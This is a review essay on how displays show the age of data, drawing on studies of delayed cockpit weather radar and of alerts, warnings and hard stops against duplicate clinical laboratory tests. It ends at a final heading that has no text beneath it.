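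Since these pilots were not flying the aircraft, a heavy workload cannot be the only reason people overlook an age label. The format may also contribute. The display gave the date and Greenwich time, for example "07/07 17:41Z", which looks much the same whether the image is 2 minutes old or 40. Five participants asked for an alert when the data were old, and four of them would have set it at 10 minutes for an aircraft flying at 200 knots.

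It is unclear how much of the neglect comes from time pressure, because neither the simulator experiments nor the NASA flights compared hurried and unhurried pilots doing the same task. The simulator pilots blamed their workload, and the researchers rated workload as high for eight of the 13 pilots with the original display and four of the 12 without one. But people can misjudge why they overlooked something, and the display itself may have caused some of the extra work.

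### Knowing the age but not where the storm is

Suppose a pilot near Richmond does everything the briefing asked. The display gives only the picture's time stamp, 19:14, and the clock shows 19:26, so the pilot works out that the picture is 12 minutes old. To use that figure, the pilot also has to know the storm's speed and direction. At 40 knots, the storm has moved 8 nautical miles since 19:14. The pilot then has to imagine the storm shifted by that distance, estimate its new distance from the aircraft, and compare that with the 5 miles the researchers required.

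A few pilots in the first experiment tried something like this. They assumed an average delay and planned to allow for it, but most of them misjudged its effect, especially near the fast storm at Richmond. Yuchnovicz and colleagues are not quite consistent here. They write in their recommendations that pilots who were aware of the age used the images correctly, but the more detailed account in their discussion is less favourable. That account fits the follow-up, in which Novacek and colleagues again saw many pilots misjudge how near the storms were and how fast they were moving.

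Assuming a fixed delay was a sensible shortcut in this method, whose weakness lay elsewhere. If the true age is between 7 and 14 minutes, a pilot who assumes 10 is wrong by at most 4 minutes, or 2.7 nautical miles for a storm moving at 40 knots. Ignoring the delay puts the same storm 4.7 to 9.3 nautical miles out of position. The fixed allowance spares a busy pilot the subtraction and removes most of the error, provided that the pilot then actually adjusts the storm's position.

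The shortcut fails when the updates stop. On some of the return flights in the NASA aircraft, no new weather data arrived for more than 40 minutes. In 40 minutes, a storm moving at 40 knots would travel almost 27 nautical miles, but a pilot who assumed the data was 10 minutes old would expect it to have moved less than 7. The exact age therefore matters most on the rare occasions when something has gone wrong, but a pilot who has relied on the shortcut for hours has little reason to check the stamp then.

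The storm's speed was harder to get right than the age of the image. The Richmond storm moved at about 40 knots in the early images and at less than 10 in the later ones. To correct for a 12-minute-old image, a pilot would have to shift the storm about 8 nautical miles at the earlier speed but less than 2 at the later one. The display showed only one image at a time, so pilots had to remember earlier images to estimate the speed. Several pilots in both experiments asked for arrows or for a replay of the last few images.

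A replay may not be enough either. Knecht and Frazier (2015), in *The Influence of Looping Next-Generation Radar on General Aviation Pilots’ Flight*, showed pilots an hour of simulated storm movement as a repeating film of 12 images. The last image showed the weather with no delay. The pilots could freeze the film, and a ring on the map marked how far the aircraft would get in half an hour. The pilots then drew the route they would fly, and a computer calculated how close it would come to the dangerous weather.

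When the storms moved, the pilots became much worse at judging how close their route would take them. The storms' speed made no apparent difference, nor did whether the gap between them was opening or closing. Knecht and Frazier expect training to help but doubt it would be enough alone, and they suggest that the display estimate the closest approach for the pilot.

The task involved predicting the future, whereas allowing for data age means working out the present from past data. The mental operation is nearly the same, because both require a person to project a storm's movement forward from an image. If pilots do this badly with fresh data and no other tasks, they are unlikely to do it well using an age label while flying an aircraft. This is an inference from one computer task with artificial weather, but it is consistent with what happened at Richmond.

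Asking operators how old the data are and where the storm is now can tell two failures apart. An operator who cannot answer the first question has missed or forgotten the label. One who answers only the first correctly has understood the label but needs help working out where the storm is now. Yuchnovicz and colleagues asked something close to the second question when they had pilots choose where the storm had been on their arrival at Richmond. All the pilots without a display correctly placed it near or over the airport. The three who placed it 5 or 10 miles away all had the display.

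Part of the operator's work in reading an age label is arithmetic, which designers can remove. The dissertation *Effect of Age of Radar Information on Pilot's Weather Related Judgment* compared clock times with a direct statement of the age. But a display that prints "12 minutes old" does only the first step of the calculation and leaves the rest to the operator.

### Sharp pictures of old weather

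Pilots at Richmond did best with the coarsest picture. Nine of 12 made a good decision with 8-kilometre squares, against five of 12 with 4-kilometre squares. The difference could be due to chance, with a probability a little under 10%. Novacek and colleagues suggest that bigger blocks of red look more alarming and make pilots less sure where the storm's edge is, so they stay further away.

Another, simpler explanation is that the software made storms look larger on the screen, because it gave each large square the colour of the worst weather anywhere inside it. Pilots who kept the same distance from the red as everyone else would then have been further from the storm. On either explanation, the coarse image may have protected them from old data without requiring them to read a label or work anything out. The coarse image made no difference over the bay, where five of 12 pilots chose well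 with either size of square.

*The Effects of NEXRAD Graphical Data Resolution and Direct Weather Viewing* (Beringer and Ball, 2004) describes a study of 32 pilots in an FAA simulator. All the pilots could see the weather outside. One group had a map without radar images, and the others had radar images made up of squares 2, 4 or 8 kilometres wide. Each image was 6 minutes old when it arrived, and a new one came every 6 minutes. As heavy rain moved in, the pilots had to decide whether to continue to Albuquerque or divert.

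Pilots with the sharpest image spent more of the cruise looking at it than those with the coarsest, and took longer to decide than those with 4-kilometre squares. Several hoped the weather would change enough to let them land. Half of the 2-kilometre group came within 10 miles of the heavy rain, while nobody in the 8-kilometre group came closer than 15 miles. However, the average distances did not differ significantly between groups.

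Fine detail is of little use in an old image of a moving storm. At 40 knots, a storm travels about 7 kilometres in 6 minutes and 15 kilometres in 12 minutes, which puts it roughly four to seven squares from its place on the 2-kilometre image. A pilot who sees a crisp edge may reasonably take it for a precise position, and then has only a small time stamp in a corner to correct that impression. Beringer and Ball did not test a label, so it is unknown how well a more prominent one would correct the impression a sharp image gives.

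Their experiment also counts against the idea that radar pictures simply make pilots reckless. Of the 24 pilots who had the pictures, 22 diverted to another airport, compared with five of the eight who had only the map. The numbers are small, but the result is the opposite of what happened over Chesapeake Bay. Being able to compare the picture with the sky may have helped the pilots in the Albuquerque simulation, who also had no patient waiting for insulin.

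### Training, warnings and later accidents

Ignorance of the delay probably doesn't fully explain the trouble, because by 2020 pilots had been told about it many times. Roger Cox, the former accident investigator who wrote the Aviation Week column, lists the 2012 safety alert, the FAA's handbook for pilots and its main manual of flight procedures, and thinks it unlikely that any current pilot is unaware of the delay.

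At an air show in 2018, however, the FAA let visiting pilots fly a simulator it had built to demonstrate the delay. Hughes (2018), who writes for the FAA, reports that most of them did not know about the delays and other limits of cockpit weather displays, and that many were surprised to find themselves in a thunderstorm or in poor visibility. This evidence is anecdotal and includes no count, but it is hard to reconcile with Cox's confidence. Pilots may not have read a published warning, or may not remember it.

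Teaching can improve what pilots know. In *Training General Aviation Pilots for Convective Weather Situations*, Blickensderfer, Lanicci and colleagues (2015) gave 74 pilots a roughly two-hour course on radar, its delays and limits, and making decisions near storms. The pilots' average score rose from 55% to 77% on a knowledge test and from 65% to 87% on a written flight scenario. They scored 79% on a scenario they had not seen before.

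To check that the gain did not come just from taking the test twice, the researchers compared 17 of the trained pilots with 17 who had watched and discussed a general film about weather. On the new scenario, the trained pilots averaged 78% and the others 66%. The whole study was done on paper in a single day. The pilots in the first NASA experiment had also known about the delay when they took off, but they forgot about it during an hour's flight. The course may well help, but its effect on a pilot in cloud with a radio call to answer is untested, and Blickensderfer and colleagues call for a trial in simulated flight.

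Pilots also have trouble reading weather information other than its age. In *Interpretability of Aviation Weather Information Displays for General Aviation*, Blickensderfer, Guinn and colleagues (2020) concluded that pilots misinterpret most of the weather reports and forecasts available to them, and suggested poor design and lack of training as possible causes. The 204 pilots they tested were young and fairly inexperienced, with an average age of 22 and a median of 131 flying hours. The pilots answered multiple-choice questions about weather products for planning a flight, so the pressure of flying cannot explain their mistakes.

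Cox also searched the NTSB's records and found 13 accidents in which the investigators' analysis mentioned the radar images. Eight were losses of control in flight, and several involved a pilot who misread the display. This count cannot show whether the warnings failed, because flights on which a pilot remembered the delay, kept well clear and landed safely produce no report.

The count also doesn't account for the number of flights. Suppose, with invented figures, that six such accidents happened in the years before a warning and seven in the same number of years after it, while the number of flights with these displays tripled. Accidents would have increased, but the rate per flight would have fallen by about 60%. Even a falling rate would not prove that the warning worked, since the displays and the pilots who buy them change too. Investigators may also look harder for a radar image, and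 write about it more often, after a safety alert.

A single accident can at least show what competed with the label for the pilot's attention. In the 2020 crash in Georgia, where the pilot aimed for a gap that had closed, a controller with a separate radar offered a heading towards a gap in the line of storms. The pilot objected that this heading pointed straight at a build-up (a growing storm cloud) and said the aircraft could go straight through another gap. The controller agreed, but warned of moderate rain starting in about a mile and lasting for four miles. About a minute later the pilot reported rain and was not heard from again. The pilot and both passengers died.

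The line of storms was moving at 25 knots, so a 10-minute-old picture would have shown it about 4 nautical miles from its actual position. Cox points out that the NTSB did not explain why the pilot preferred the display to the controller, and wonders whether something other than the delay influenced that choice. The pilot had 1,178 hours of experience and had written in a logbook about dodging thunderstorms on an earlier flight. The pilot may also have objected to the controller's heading because of what was visible through the windscreen. If so, the pilot was combining a current view of one cloud with an old picture of the gap beside it, and an age label would have had to make clear that only the picture was out of date.

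## Choosing how to show age

A weather display that prints "14:32 UTC", the standard time in aviation, leaves the pilot to work out how old the picture is and where the storm is now. Other kinds of age label leave less for the pilot to work out.

| Form | Example | What the operator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | "14:32 UTC" | Find the current time, subtract, and judge what has changed |
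| Elapsed time | "12 min old" | Judge what has changed in 12 minutes |
| Colour band | Amber text | Remember what amber means for this kind of data, and judge what has changed |
| Fading or broken outline | A pale or dashed symbol | Notice it, recognise that it means age, and guess how old the data are |
| Trail of past positions | The storm's last few outlines | Continue the movement from the last outline to the present |
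| Projection to the present | An outline where the storm should be now | Decide how far to trust it |

### Reading the age

Cockpit weather systems have never used a single format to show the age of their data. Some print the time of issue, while Garmin's puts a minus sign in front of the elapsed time. Lesheng Hua lists these formats in the dissertation *Effect of Age of Radar Information on Pilot’s Weather Related Judgment* (2014) and tests three ways of showing age.

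Twenty-one students at the University of Oklahoma saw pairs of radar images for 10 seconds and clicked on the more recent image in each pair. Both images in a pair had the same kind of label, which was one of three: the elapsed time, such as "-3mins"; the observation time and the current time in UTC; or a clock face with a red wedge between the minute hands for those two times. Each student judged 45 pairs with each kind of label, 15 for each of three ranges of image age.

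| Label | Correct overall | 1–9 min old | 10–19 min old | 20–29 min old | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 93.4% | 96% | 94% | about 90% | 2.03 s |
| Clock face | 74.6% | 84% | 81% | 59% | 2.64 s |
| UTC times | 74.3% | 79% | 69% | 75% | 3.38 s |

Guessing would give 50%, so the UTC result is poor. A student who knew the answer half the time and guessed the rest would score 75%. The clock face worked fairly well for recent images but was little better than guessing for old ones, because two large wedges look much alike. This is a problem for an age label because the oldest data usually need the most care.

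The experiment measured how well people read a label, not how well they fly. The students had nothing else to do and had been told to use the label, so the results cannot show whether a busy pilot would look at it. The UTC task was easier than the one in a cockpit because the current time was on the image, but harder because the students had to work out and compare two ages. Even so, the result supports removing the need to subtract, which the pilots in the first NASA experiment said they were too busy to do.

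Elapsed time is correct only while the display keeps updating it, a weakness that a test with still images could not reveal. If the software freezes, "3 min old" may stay on the screen for half an hour, whereas an observation time such as "14:32 UTC" remains correct. The observation time also means the same thing to a pilot and a controller looking at different screens. It therefore makes sense to put the elapsed time where the operator looks first and keep the observation time beside it in smaller type.

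### Colours, faded symbols and worn cards

A designer who uses colour bands decides in advance which ages deserve attention. The operator no longer has to read a number but has to remember what each colour means. Hua describes a cockpit system that colours the button for each weather product according to its freshness, and notes that users have to learn how often each product normally arrives. Bands also hide age differences within them: if amber starts at 15 minutes, pictures 14 and 16 minutes old look different, but pictures 16 and 29 minutes old look the same.

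Fading an old symbol, blurring it or breaking its outline puts the warning on the item itself, so the operator doesn't have to look in a corner of the screen. In *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task* (2002), Finger and Bisantz tested degraded symbols as a way to show uncertainty rather than age. They first found that people could rank the symbols by how uncertain they looked. Participants then decided whether contacts on a simulated radar screen were friendly or hostile, using degraded symbols, normal symbols with a numerical probability, or degraded symbols with the probability. Those with degraded symbols alone did better than the other groups on some measures and as well on the others.

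This is good evidence that people can use a visual sign of doubt without a number next to it. But the doubt was about the contact's identity, not the age of its position, and an operator who sees a blurred aircraft may not know which one the blur represents. Some visual signs also have other meanings already. Aleva and Schaffner (2005) report in *Visualization of Uncertainty* that a dotted outline in the US military's standard map symbols marks something planned or expected. An officer could therefore mistake an old sighting with a dotted outline for a future movement. Palmer and colleagues (2008), in *Enhancing Air Traffic Displays via Perceptual Cues*, used size and contrast to show an aircraft's altitude. On such a display, an operator could take a pale symbol to mean that the aircraft is at a different altitude.

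Fading also makes the symbol harder to see. If an aircraft's signal drops out, a display that fades its last known position with every sweep will have nearly erased it by the time the controller starts looking for it. A dashed outline at full brightness avoids this problem, as long as dashes have no other meaning on that screen.

Mission planners in the armed forces have the same problem, though their data goes out of date more slowly. Their plans contain recommended settings for sensors and radars, which official sources revise from time to time, but the planning software does not update the plans or show how old the settings are. *Techniques for Managing Stale Mission Information through Card-Based Interfaces* (von Kelsch, Kane and Muller, 2017) proposes showing the parts of a plan as cards that look worn when their contents are old. The designs vary the border's texture and thickness,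 the background colour and the card's place on the screen. An icon in the title shows that several items on the card are out of date, highlighting marks the individual values, and an expiry date shows how long the information is valid.

Combining the worn look with highlighting is sensible, because the wear can draw attention to a card and the highlighting can show what to check. But the evidence is thin. von Kelsch and colleagues report only preliminary, informal evaluations of whether the designs were usable and useful, and they have not yet shown that the cards reduce errors, as they expect. The metaphor may also mislead. Paper cards wear out through handling, so a planner might think a worn card is a popular one. Gradual wear also suggests that the data slowly become less reliable, but a radar setting is correct until somebody replaces it. For such data, a mark that reads "newer setting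 available" would be more accurate than a frayed edge, if the system can detect that a newer setting exists.

### Trails of past positions

A trail shows where something has been, and so roughly where it is going. It helps only if the operator can tell the old positions from the new one and knows how much time separates them. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a particle accelerator's control room, describes plots that draw new readings over old ones to show change but do little to show when each reading arrived. It recommends making live data stand out from the background, such as green on light grey.

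Drawing positions instead of listing them can help people in a hurry, even when earlier positions don't help predict the next one. Schwartz (1984), in *Optional Stopping Performance Under Graphic and Numeric CRT Formatting*, had students follow simulated hurricanes across a grid towards a city. At each step the storm came one column closer, with a 30% chance of also moving up a row and a 30% chance of moving down a row. The students could wait, evacuate or commit to staying. Evacuation became more costly with every step, and staying led to 1,500 simulated deaths if the storm hit. Some students saw the track drawn on a grid, and others saw the same positions as a list of latitudes and longitudes.

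In the first experiment, 56 students worked at their own pace, and about 77% of their decisions were correct with either display. In the second, 36 students used both formats while the computer moved the storm at a fixed rate. The early decisions were easy because waiting was nearly always right. The choice was harder at the storm's last four positions before the city, where students decided correctly 53% of the time with the drawn track and 47 to 48% with the list.

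The advantage was 1 percentage point when the storm moved every 1.63 seconds, 8 points at 0.7 seconds and 5 points at 0.3 seconds. Schwartz found that this dependence on speed was statistically significant across all the decisions together, but not for the late decisions alone. The link with time pressure is therefore plausible but not firm.

The storms moved at random, so the past track could not help predict the next position. The benefit must have come from taking in the storm's position more easily. Real storms do follow trends, and Schwartz expected a larger advantage with them. The experiments did not involve old data, though, since the last position shown was always the current one.

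The students tended to decide too late, which is a reason for caution about using age labels to encourage people to wait for newer data. On average, they waited 0.39 updates past the best moment to act when they set their own pace, and 1.49 updates when the pace was forced. The extra information seemed to help the students who had time to use it but not those under pressure.

### Working out where the storm is now

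An elapsed-time label leaves pilots to work out where a storm is now, and Hua's second experiment tested this step. The 31 student and more experienced pilots saw radar images labelled 5, 10 or 20 minutes old. A cross marked where part of a storm had been at the time of the image, and the pilots clicked where that part should be now. To judge the storm's movement, they had either a replay of ten images or a still image with an arrow giving speed and direction.

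On average, the pilots placed the storm 6.8 nautical miles from its true position when the image was 5 minutes old, 7.0 at 10 minutes and 11.2 at 20 minutes. These errors are large, even though the pilots had the image's correct age and the storm's movement and did not have to fly an aircraft at the same time.

Correcting for the delay barely helped pilots with the 5-minute-old images. According to the dissertation's measurements, the storms had moved 7.1 nautical miles on average, so a pilot who ignored the delay and clicked on the cross would have done about as well. Those measurements are odd, because 7.1 miles in 5 minutes is a speed of about 85 knots, and Hua's design allowed for movements of only 2 to 5 miles. If the design figures are right, the pilots would have done better to ignore the delay. With the 20-minute-old images, the correction reduced the average error from 17.8 nautical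 miles to 11.2, based on the measured distances.

The pilots seem to have shifted all their estimates towards a typical storm speed. On average, they estimated that slow storms moved 10.2 nautical miles when the true distance was 5.8, and that fast storms moved 14.5 when it was 19.0. Underestimating a fast storm's movement is the more dangerous mistake if the storm is approaching.

The age label also did not make participants less confident. After marking the storm's position, they estimated its distance from the aircraft, and their average confidence in that estimate was about 80% regardless of the image's age. They said afterwards that longer delays had made them less certain, but their confidence ratings did not reflect this. They did rate the situation as somewhat less safe when the delay was longer.

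In *Effects of Delayed Radar Information on Distance Estimation* (Hua, Ling and Thomas, 2015), pilots usually judged the storm to be closer to the aircraft than it was. Hua, Ling and Thomas attribute this to caution about the uncertainty caused by the delay. That explanation is doubtful, because the underestimate was about 10 nautical miles with 5-minute-old images but less than 5 with 20-minute-old ones. If old data had made the pilots cautious, the underestimate should have grown with the delay.

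Overall, pilots made about equally large errors with the replay and the arrow, although 29 of the 31 preferred the replay, so preference is a poor basis for choosing between them. In *The Effect of NEXRAD Image Looping and National Convective Weather Forecast Product*, Burgess and Thomas (2004) gave one group of pilots a replay and another a storm forecast laid over the radar image. Both groups understood the weather better than a third group with only conventional sources, but Burgess and Thomas concluded that both displays left out information pilots needed and would require substantial training.

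### Projecting the picture to the present

A computer can do the extrapolation that pilots do badly. In *Exploring General Aviation Pilots' Response to Graphical Presentation of Probabilistic Weather*, Knecht (2019) built simulated displays that showed three past radar images, then one for "now" and three for the next half hour. The image for "now" was also a forecast, because the latest radar data were already out of date. The 18 pilots preferred the forecast displays to one with only past images and thought the forecasts would keep them safer. Their opinions varied a good deal, and Knecht did not measure how far the pilots stayed from the storms.

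Projecting a storm's position as a single crisp outline hides uncertainty, because it shows a storm where no radar has seen one and doesn't indicate that the storm may have turned or grown. Leaving the projection out doesn't remove that uncertainty, because operators then have to make the same projection mentally, with errors like those in Hua's experiment and no drop in confidence. Dumont and colleagues reported errors of about 0.8 nautical miles over 15 minutes for software that shifted radar pictures forward, while Hua's pilots were off by 7 miles after 10 minutes. The two studies used different storms and measured error differently, but the gap is too wide to dismiss.

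It is better to draw the uncertainty as well. If a storm was observed 12 minutes ago and has kept moving at 30 to 50 knots, it has travelled 6 to 10 nautical miles. The display can show the last observed outline in grey and a shaded band covering the places where the storm's front edge could be now, so the pilot can see what the radar observed and what the computer calculated. The band has a side effect that Knecht points out for forecasts that combine several predictions. The combined area is always larger than any single prediction, so pilots may keep further away just because the shape is bigger. That is harmless if there is plenty of room to go around, but otherwise it could close off a safe route.

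Projections will sometimes be wrong, and Wickens, Gempler and Morphew (2000) tested the effect on pilots in *Workload and Reliability of Predictor Displays in Aircraft Traffic Avoidance*. Pilots in a simulator had to avoid another aircraft using a display that predicted both flight paths. The predictions improved their performance and reduced the workload they reported. In a second experiment the predictions were occasionally wrong, and the pilots performed worse, especially when the faulty prediction showed a complicated encounter. But they knew how unreliable the predictions were and divided their attention fairly sensibly between the prediction and the aircraft's actual position, which is a reason to keep the observed position on the screen.

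A system can also report how much confidence its current output deserves. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this with 30 flight instructors and an aid that helped pilots detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. Each instructor flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half saw a continuously updated measure of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, was more likely to reverse a first response that was not working, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

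Confidence differs from age, since fresh data can be doubtful for other reasons. Still, the comparison in the icing experiment resembles the choice between a general warning that radar pictures may be up to 14 minutes old and a live figure for the picture on the screen. The overall figure in the experiment was true, but pilots could not use it to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. For a projected storm, the width of the band could serve as the confidence measure, growing as the last observation gets older.

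### Marks on every item

A second objection is that age labels would clutter the display. A controller may have 40 aircraft on the screen, and 40 labels reading "8 s" would cover the map and add almost no information. Aleva and Schaffner report a pilot study of military symbols that could carry up to ten kinds of information, such as whose side a unit is on and whether it is in the air. People began to lose information when a symbol showed more than four or five kinds. They also describe an experimental symbol shaped like an apple. Its colour shows the age of the data, and its skin is shiny for sensor data and rough for data from a database. The length of the stem shows fuel, the width of the stem shows weapons, and a cloud marks conflicting data. Movement of the apple can show one more kind of information. Age and origin would have to compete with the other information for attention.

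The limit of four or five was a preliminary finding for one set of symbols, and some additions do not burden the operator. In the experiment by Wickens and colleagues, extra layers of prediction made the display more complex, but the pilots did not seem to look at it for longer, judging by how well they did a second task. The predictions saved the pilots work. An age label takes up space and saves little work if the operator still has to convert it into something useful.

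The usual remedy is to mark only the items older than the limit for their type and to show the age of the others on request. Items without a known observation time then need their own mark, because operators will otherwise take them for fresh. The screen also needs a visible sign that the age check is running. Without one, old data would look fresh if the check failed.

Another way to reduce clutter is to remove old items. *Transactional Panorama* (2023), a study of data dashboards, describes a trade-off between invisibility, the total time for which the charts a person is trying to read are blank, and staleness, the total time for which they show outdated results. If new data arrive and four charts take 10 seconds to recalculate, blanking them produces 40 chart-seconds of invisibility, and leaving the old results up produces 40 chart-seconds of staleness. Which is worse depends on the use.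 On a weather map, removing an old storm outline can be worse than keeping it, because the outline at least warns that there was a storm, and an empty patch looks like clear air. A display that removes old weather data should therefore show "no data" in their place.

### Rewriting one line

Suppose it is 14:44 UTC and a pilot is 10 minutes from landing. At 14:32, radar showed a storm 15 nautical miles from the airport, moving straight towards it at 30 to 50 knots. The display reads "Radar 14:32 UTC", which is the true observation time.

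The first change is to have the label read "Radar 12 min old". This requires only a working clock. Based on Hua's first experiment, it should make the label quicker to read and easier to interpret correctly, but the pilot still has to work out where the storm is now.

If the system also has the storm's speed and direction, the line can become "Storm now about 5–9 NM from airport". That removes the step at which the pilots in Hua's second experiment made such large errors, but the pilot still has to work out whether the storm or the aircraft will reach the airport first. If the system also has the aircraft's arrival time, it can show both times: "Storm reaches airport in 6–18 min. You land in 10." The range matters because a single figure based on 40 knots would be 10.5 minutes, which looks like just enough time to land.

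The line could go further and read "Divert", but a wrong instruction can do more harm than a wrong description. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes an experiment in which 27 pilots flew simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had one that described the situation, and nine had one that told them what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than those without an aid, especially if the aid gave instructions. The system may also lack information the pilot has, such as how much fuel is left.

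The line has to change again if the updates stop. If no new picture has arrived by 14:52, the storm could be anywhere from 5 nautical miles short of the airport to nearly 2 miles past it. A more useful line would then be "No radar since 14:32. Storm may be over airport." The clock time is worth showing prominently again, because the pilot can read it to the controller and ask what the controller's radar shows now.

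## Label, warning or block: evidence from clinical ordering

When a doctor orders a blood test, hospital software can show the date of the last result, make the doctor respond to it, or refuse the order, whereas a cockpit display can only show a pilot how old the radar picture is. Hospitals have tried all three approaches on real orders, in some cases assigning patients at random, so the evidence goes well beyond simulator studies of a few dozen pilots.

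Doctors usually make the opposite mistake from the pilots near Richmond, who relied on a picture that was too old. A doctor who repeats a test too soon already has a recent enough result, but hasn't noticed it or doesn't trust it. The date on the screen therefore gives the doctor a reason to rely on existing data. A trial in which the date reduces repeat testing shows that a date can change what a busy person does, but not that it would stop anyone from relying on stale data.

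### Three strengths of intervention

The HbA1c blood test reflects a patient's average blood sugar over roughly the past three months, so a nine-day-old result is still good for most purposes. Suppose a hospital doctor starts to order another test.

A passive display shows a line next to the order, such as "Last HbA1c 6.4%, 9 days ago", and the doctor can sign without looking at it. An interruptive alert shows the same line in a box on top of the order, and the doctor has to click something to continue. A hard stop prevents the doctor from completing the order until they persuade someone else, such as the laboratory, to release it.

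The designer of an alert also has to choose a default. The software can keep the order for a test unless the doctor cancels it, or cancel the order unless the doctor asks to keep it. If a doctor clicks the nearest button just to close the alert, the default determines whether the test goes ahead.

Hospitals use the names loosely. Many call a dismissible alert a "soft stop". *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* uses "hard stop" for any prompt that a prescriber must respond to, and that definition would include an ordinary interruptive alert. Before comparing results from two hospitals, it helps to check what each one required doctors to do.

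### Showing the last result

Tierney, McDonald and colleagues (1987), in *Computerized display of past test results*, compared clinic visits with and without a computer display of the patient's earlier results. Over 13 weeks, doctors ordered about 8% fewer tests with the display (510 per 1,000 visits, compared with 553 without it), and charges were 13% lower. The figures for individual tests without the display add up to 558, which would make the difference in tests ordered nearly 9%.

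The effect differed from test to test. Doctors ordered 40 electrocardiograms per 1,000 visits without the display and 26 with it, but blood counts fell only from 145 to 135, and urine analyses and urine cultures went up. Doctors ordered the rarer tests too few times to support firm conclusions. Still, a rise would not be surprising, because the display showed earlier results as well as their dates, and an abnormal result can be a good reason to test again.

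Passive displays of prices have had mixed effects. In *The effect on test ordering of informing physicians of the charges* (1990), half of 121 physicians saw the price of each test as they ordered it. They ordered fewer tests while the prices were displayed, but the effect did not last after the display was turned off. *Does the computerized display of charges affect inpatient ancillary test utilization?*, a randomised trial with hospital inpatients, found no significant effect. Laboratory charges per admission were 13.3% lower than a year earlier, but the fall coincided with a restriction on ordering, not with the introduction of the price display. Without a control group, the hospital might well have credited the display. The age of data is a different kind of information from price, but a doctor can likewise sign an order without reading it.

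### Interrupting the order

*A randomized trial of a computer-based intervention* (Bates, Kuperman and colleagues, 1999) tested reminders for 15 weeks among all the inpatients of a large teaching hospital. A reminder appeared when a doctor ordered an apparently redundant test for one of the 5,700 patients in the intervention group. Doctors used the usual ordering system for the 5,886 patients in the control group.

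Doctors cancelled 300 of 437 tests (69%) after a reminder. This figure overstates the effect, because many redundant tests are not performed even without a reminder. The laboratory performed 51% of redundant tests in the control group and 27% in the intervention group, so the reminders roughly halved the share that went ahead.

Even so, the hospital saved only about $35,000 a year in laboratory charges. Only 44% of the redundant tests that the laboratory performed had a computer order, the software screened only half of the computer orders, and doctors overrode almost a third of the reminders. Together, these figures suggest that reminders could cancel very roughly 15% of redundant tests. Any age label has the same weakness if people can do the same task without seeing the screen it is on.

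*Point of care randomization (POCR) engine* (Sarkisian, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of an alert that showed the date and value of the patient's last HbA1c. The trial ran in three UCLA hospitals from May to August 2025. Whenever a clinician began to order an HbA1c within 30 days of the last one, the software enrolled the patient and randomly assigned them to the alert or to usual care. Clinicians signed 18 orders for the 172 patients in the alert group (10%) and 104 for the 161 in the control group (65%).

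That is a very large effect, but the alert did more than show a date. It also included a note that repeating the test within 30 days is generally not recommended, and it removed the order unless the clinician asked to keep it. The trial cannot show how much each part contributed. Removing orders by default may have mattered a good deal, but clinicians also seem to have reconsidered some orders, since they clicked "lab still needed" for 34 patients and then left 16 of those orders unsigned. One clinician who wanted the test explained that the patient had had a pancreas transplant, which can make even a recent value out of date.

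Sarkisian and colleagues counted orders but did not check whether any of the tests that clinicians gave up would have been useful. The trial therefore shows that the alert changed decisions, but not how many of the changes were right, though the guideline against early repeats suggests that most were.

*Reducing inappropriate infectious disease serology tests through the use of decision support* (Weyant, Zelyas and colleagues, 2026), a much larger field study from the Canadian province of Alberta, followed 1.7 million orders for blood tests for infections over a year. The software showed alerts for 23,053 of them, with the date of any earlier test. Clinicians overrode only 146 alerts, or 0.6%. But the laboratories had changed too much for a comparison with earlier years, so the study cannot show how many of the tests clinicians would have dropped anyway. Weyant and colleagues also acknowledge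 that some clinicians may have accepted the alert without reviewing it.

Only 15% of the Alberta alerts concerned a test repeated within a few days. In 83%, the patient had already tested positive, often for antibodies that can stay in the blood for decades. A positive result from 2014 may therefore be as good as a new one, and an alert based on a single age limit would have encouraged clinicians to repeat the test.

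In Alberta, as in Bates's study, some orders bypassed the alerts, because many doctors there order on paper. To catch these orders, the laboratory's computer applied similar rules when the samples arrived. It cancelled another 90,749 tests, about four times as many as the alerts had prevented, but the patients had already given blood by then.

### Making the warning harder to dismiss

Ordinary pop-ups had failed to prevent duplicate tests at the Cleveland Clinic. Gary Procop, who led the work there, told Physician's Weekly that doctors rarely read them and often clicked through to reach their next task. The clinic then put a hard stop on more than 1,200 tests that a committee thought no patient needed more than once a day. According to a summary on the website IVTeam, the hard stop blocked 11,790 duplicates in two years and saved $183,586, with no reported harm to patients.

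*Reducing duplicate testing* (2015), from the same group, compared the hard stop with an alert that doctors could dismiss without justification. To get past the hard stop, a doctor had to telephone the laboratory and justify the test. The hard stop was effective 92.3% of the time and the alert 42.6%, and the savings were $16.08 per hard stop and $3.52 per alert.

The comparison was not randomised. The clinic's main campus had the hard stop and its regional hospitals had the alert. In Maguire's *Shutting down orders for duplicate tests*, Procop explains that many regional doctors might still write orders by hand and give them to a clerk, who would be stuck between the doctor and the block. The two groups also probably ordered different tests, since dividing the saving per alert by the success rate gives about $17 per test prevented by the hard stop and about $8 per test prevented by the alert.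 Differences in hospitals and tests may therefore explain some of the gap in success, though it is hard to attribute all 50 percentage points to them.

*Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) describes another hospital, which tried both methods one after the other. The aim was to stop doctors from testing for *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that causes diarrhoea, when patients were taking laxatives, which also cause diarrhoea. A dismissible alert did not lower the hospital's official infection rate, even though a physician spent six months contacting everyone who ignored it. A hard stop did lower the rate, but the rate is based on positive tests, so it can fall because doctors test less, even if just as many patients are ill.

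There are more studies of drug orders, but the evidence is not much firmer. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 69 studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, and 58 of them reported better prescribing. Benefits were more common in the weaker designs, with 50 of 56 non-randomised studies finding one but only 8 of 13 randomised trials. All four studies of purely passive alerts also found a benefit, but none was randomised. Designers therefore have less evidence for preferring a pop-up to a well-placed line of text than the popularity of pop-ups suggests.

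### How frequent warnings lose their effect

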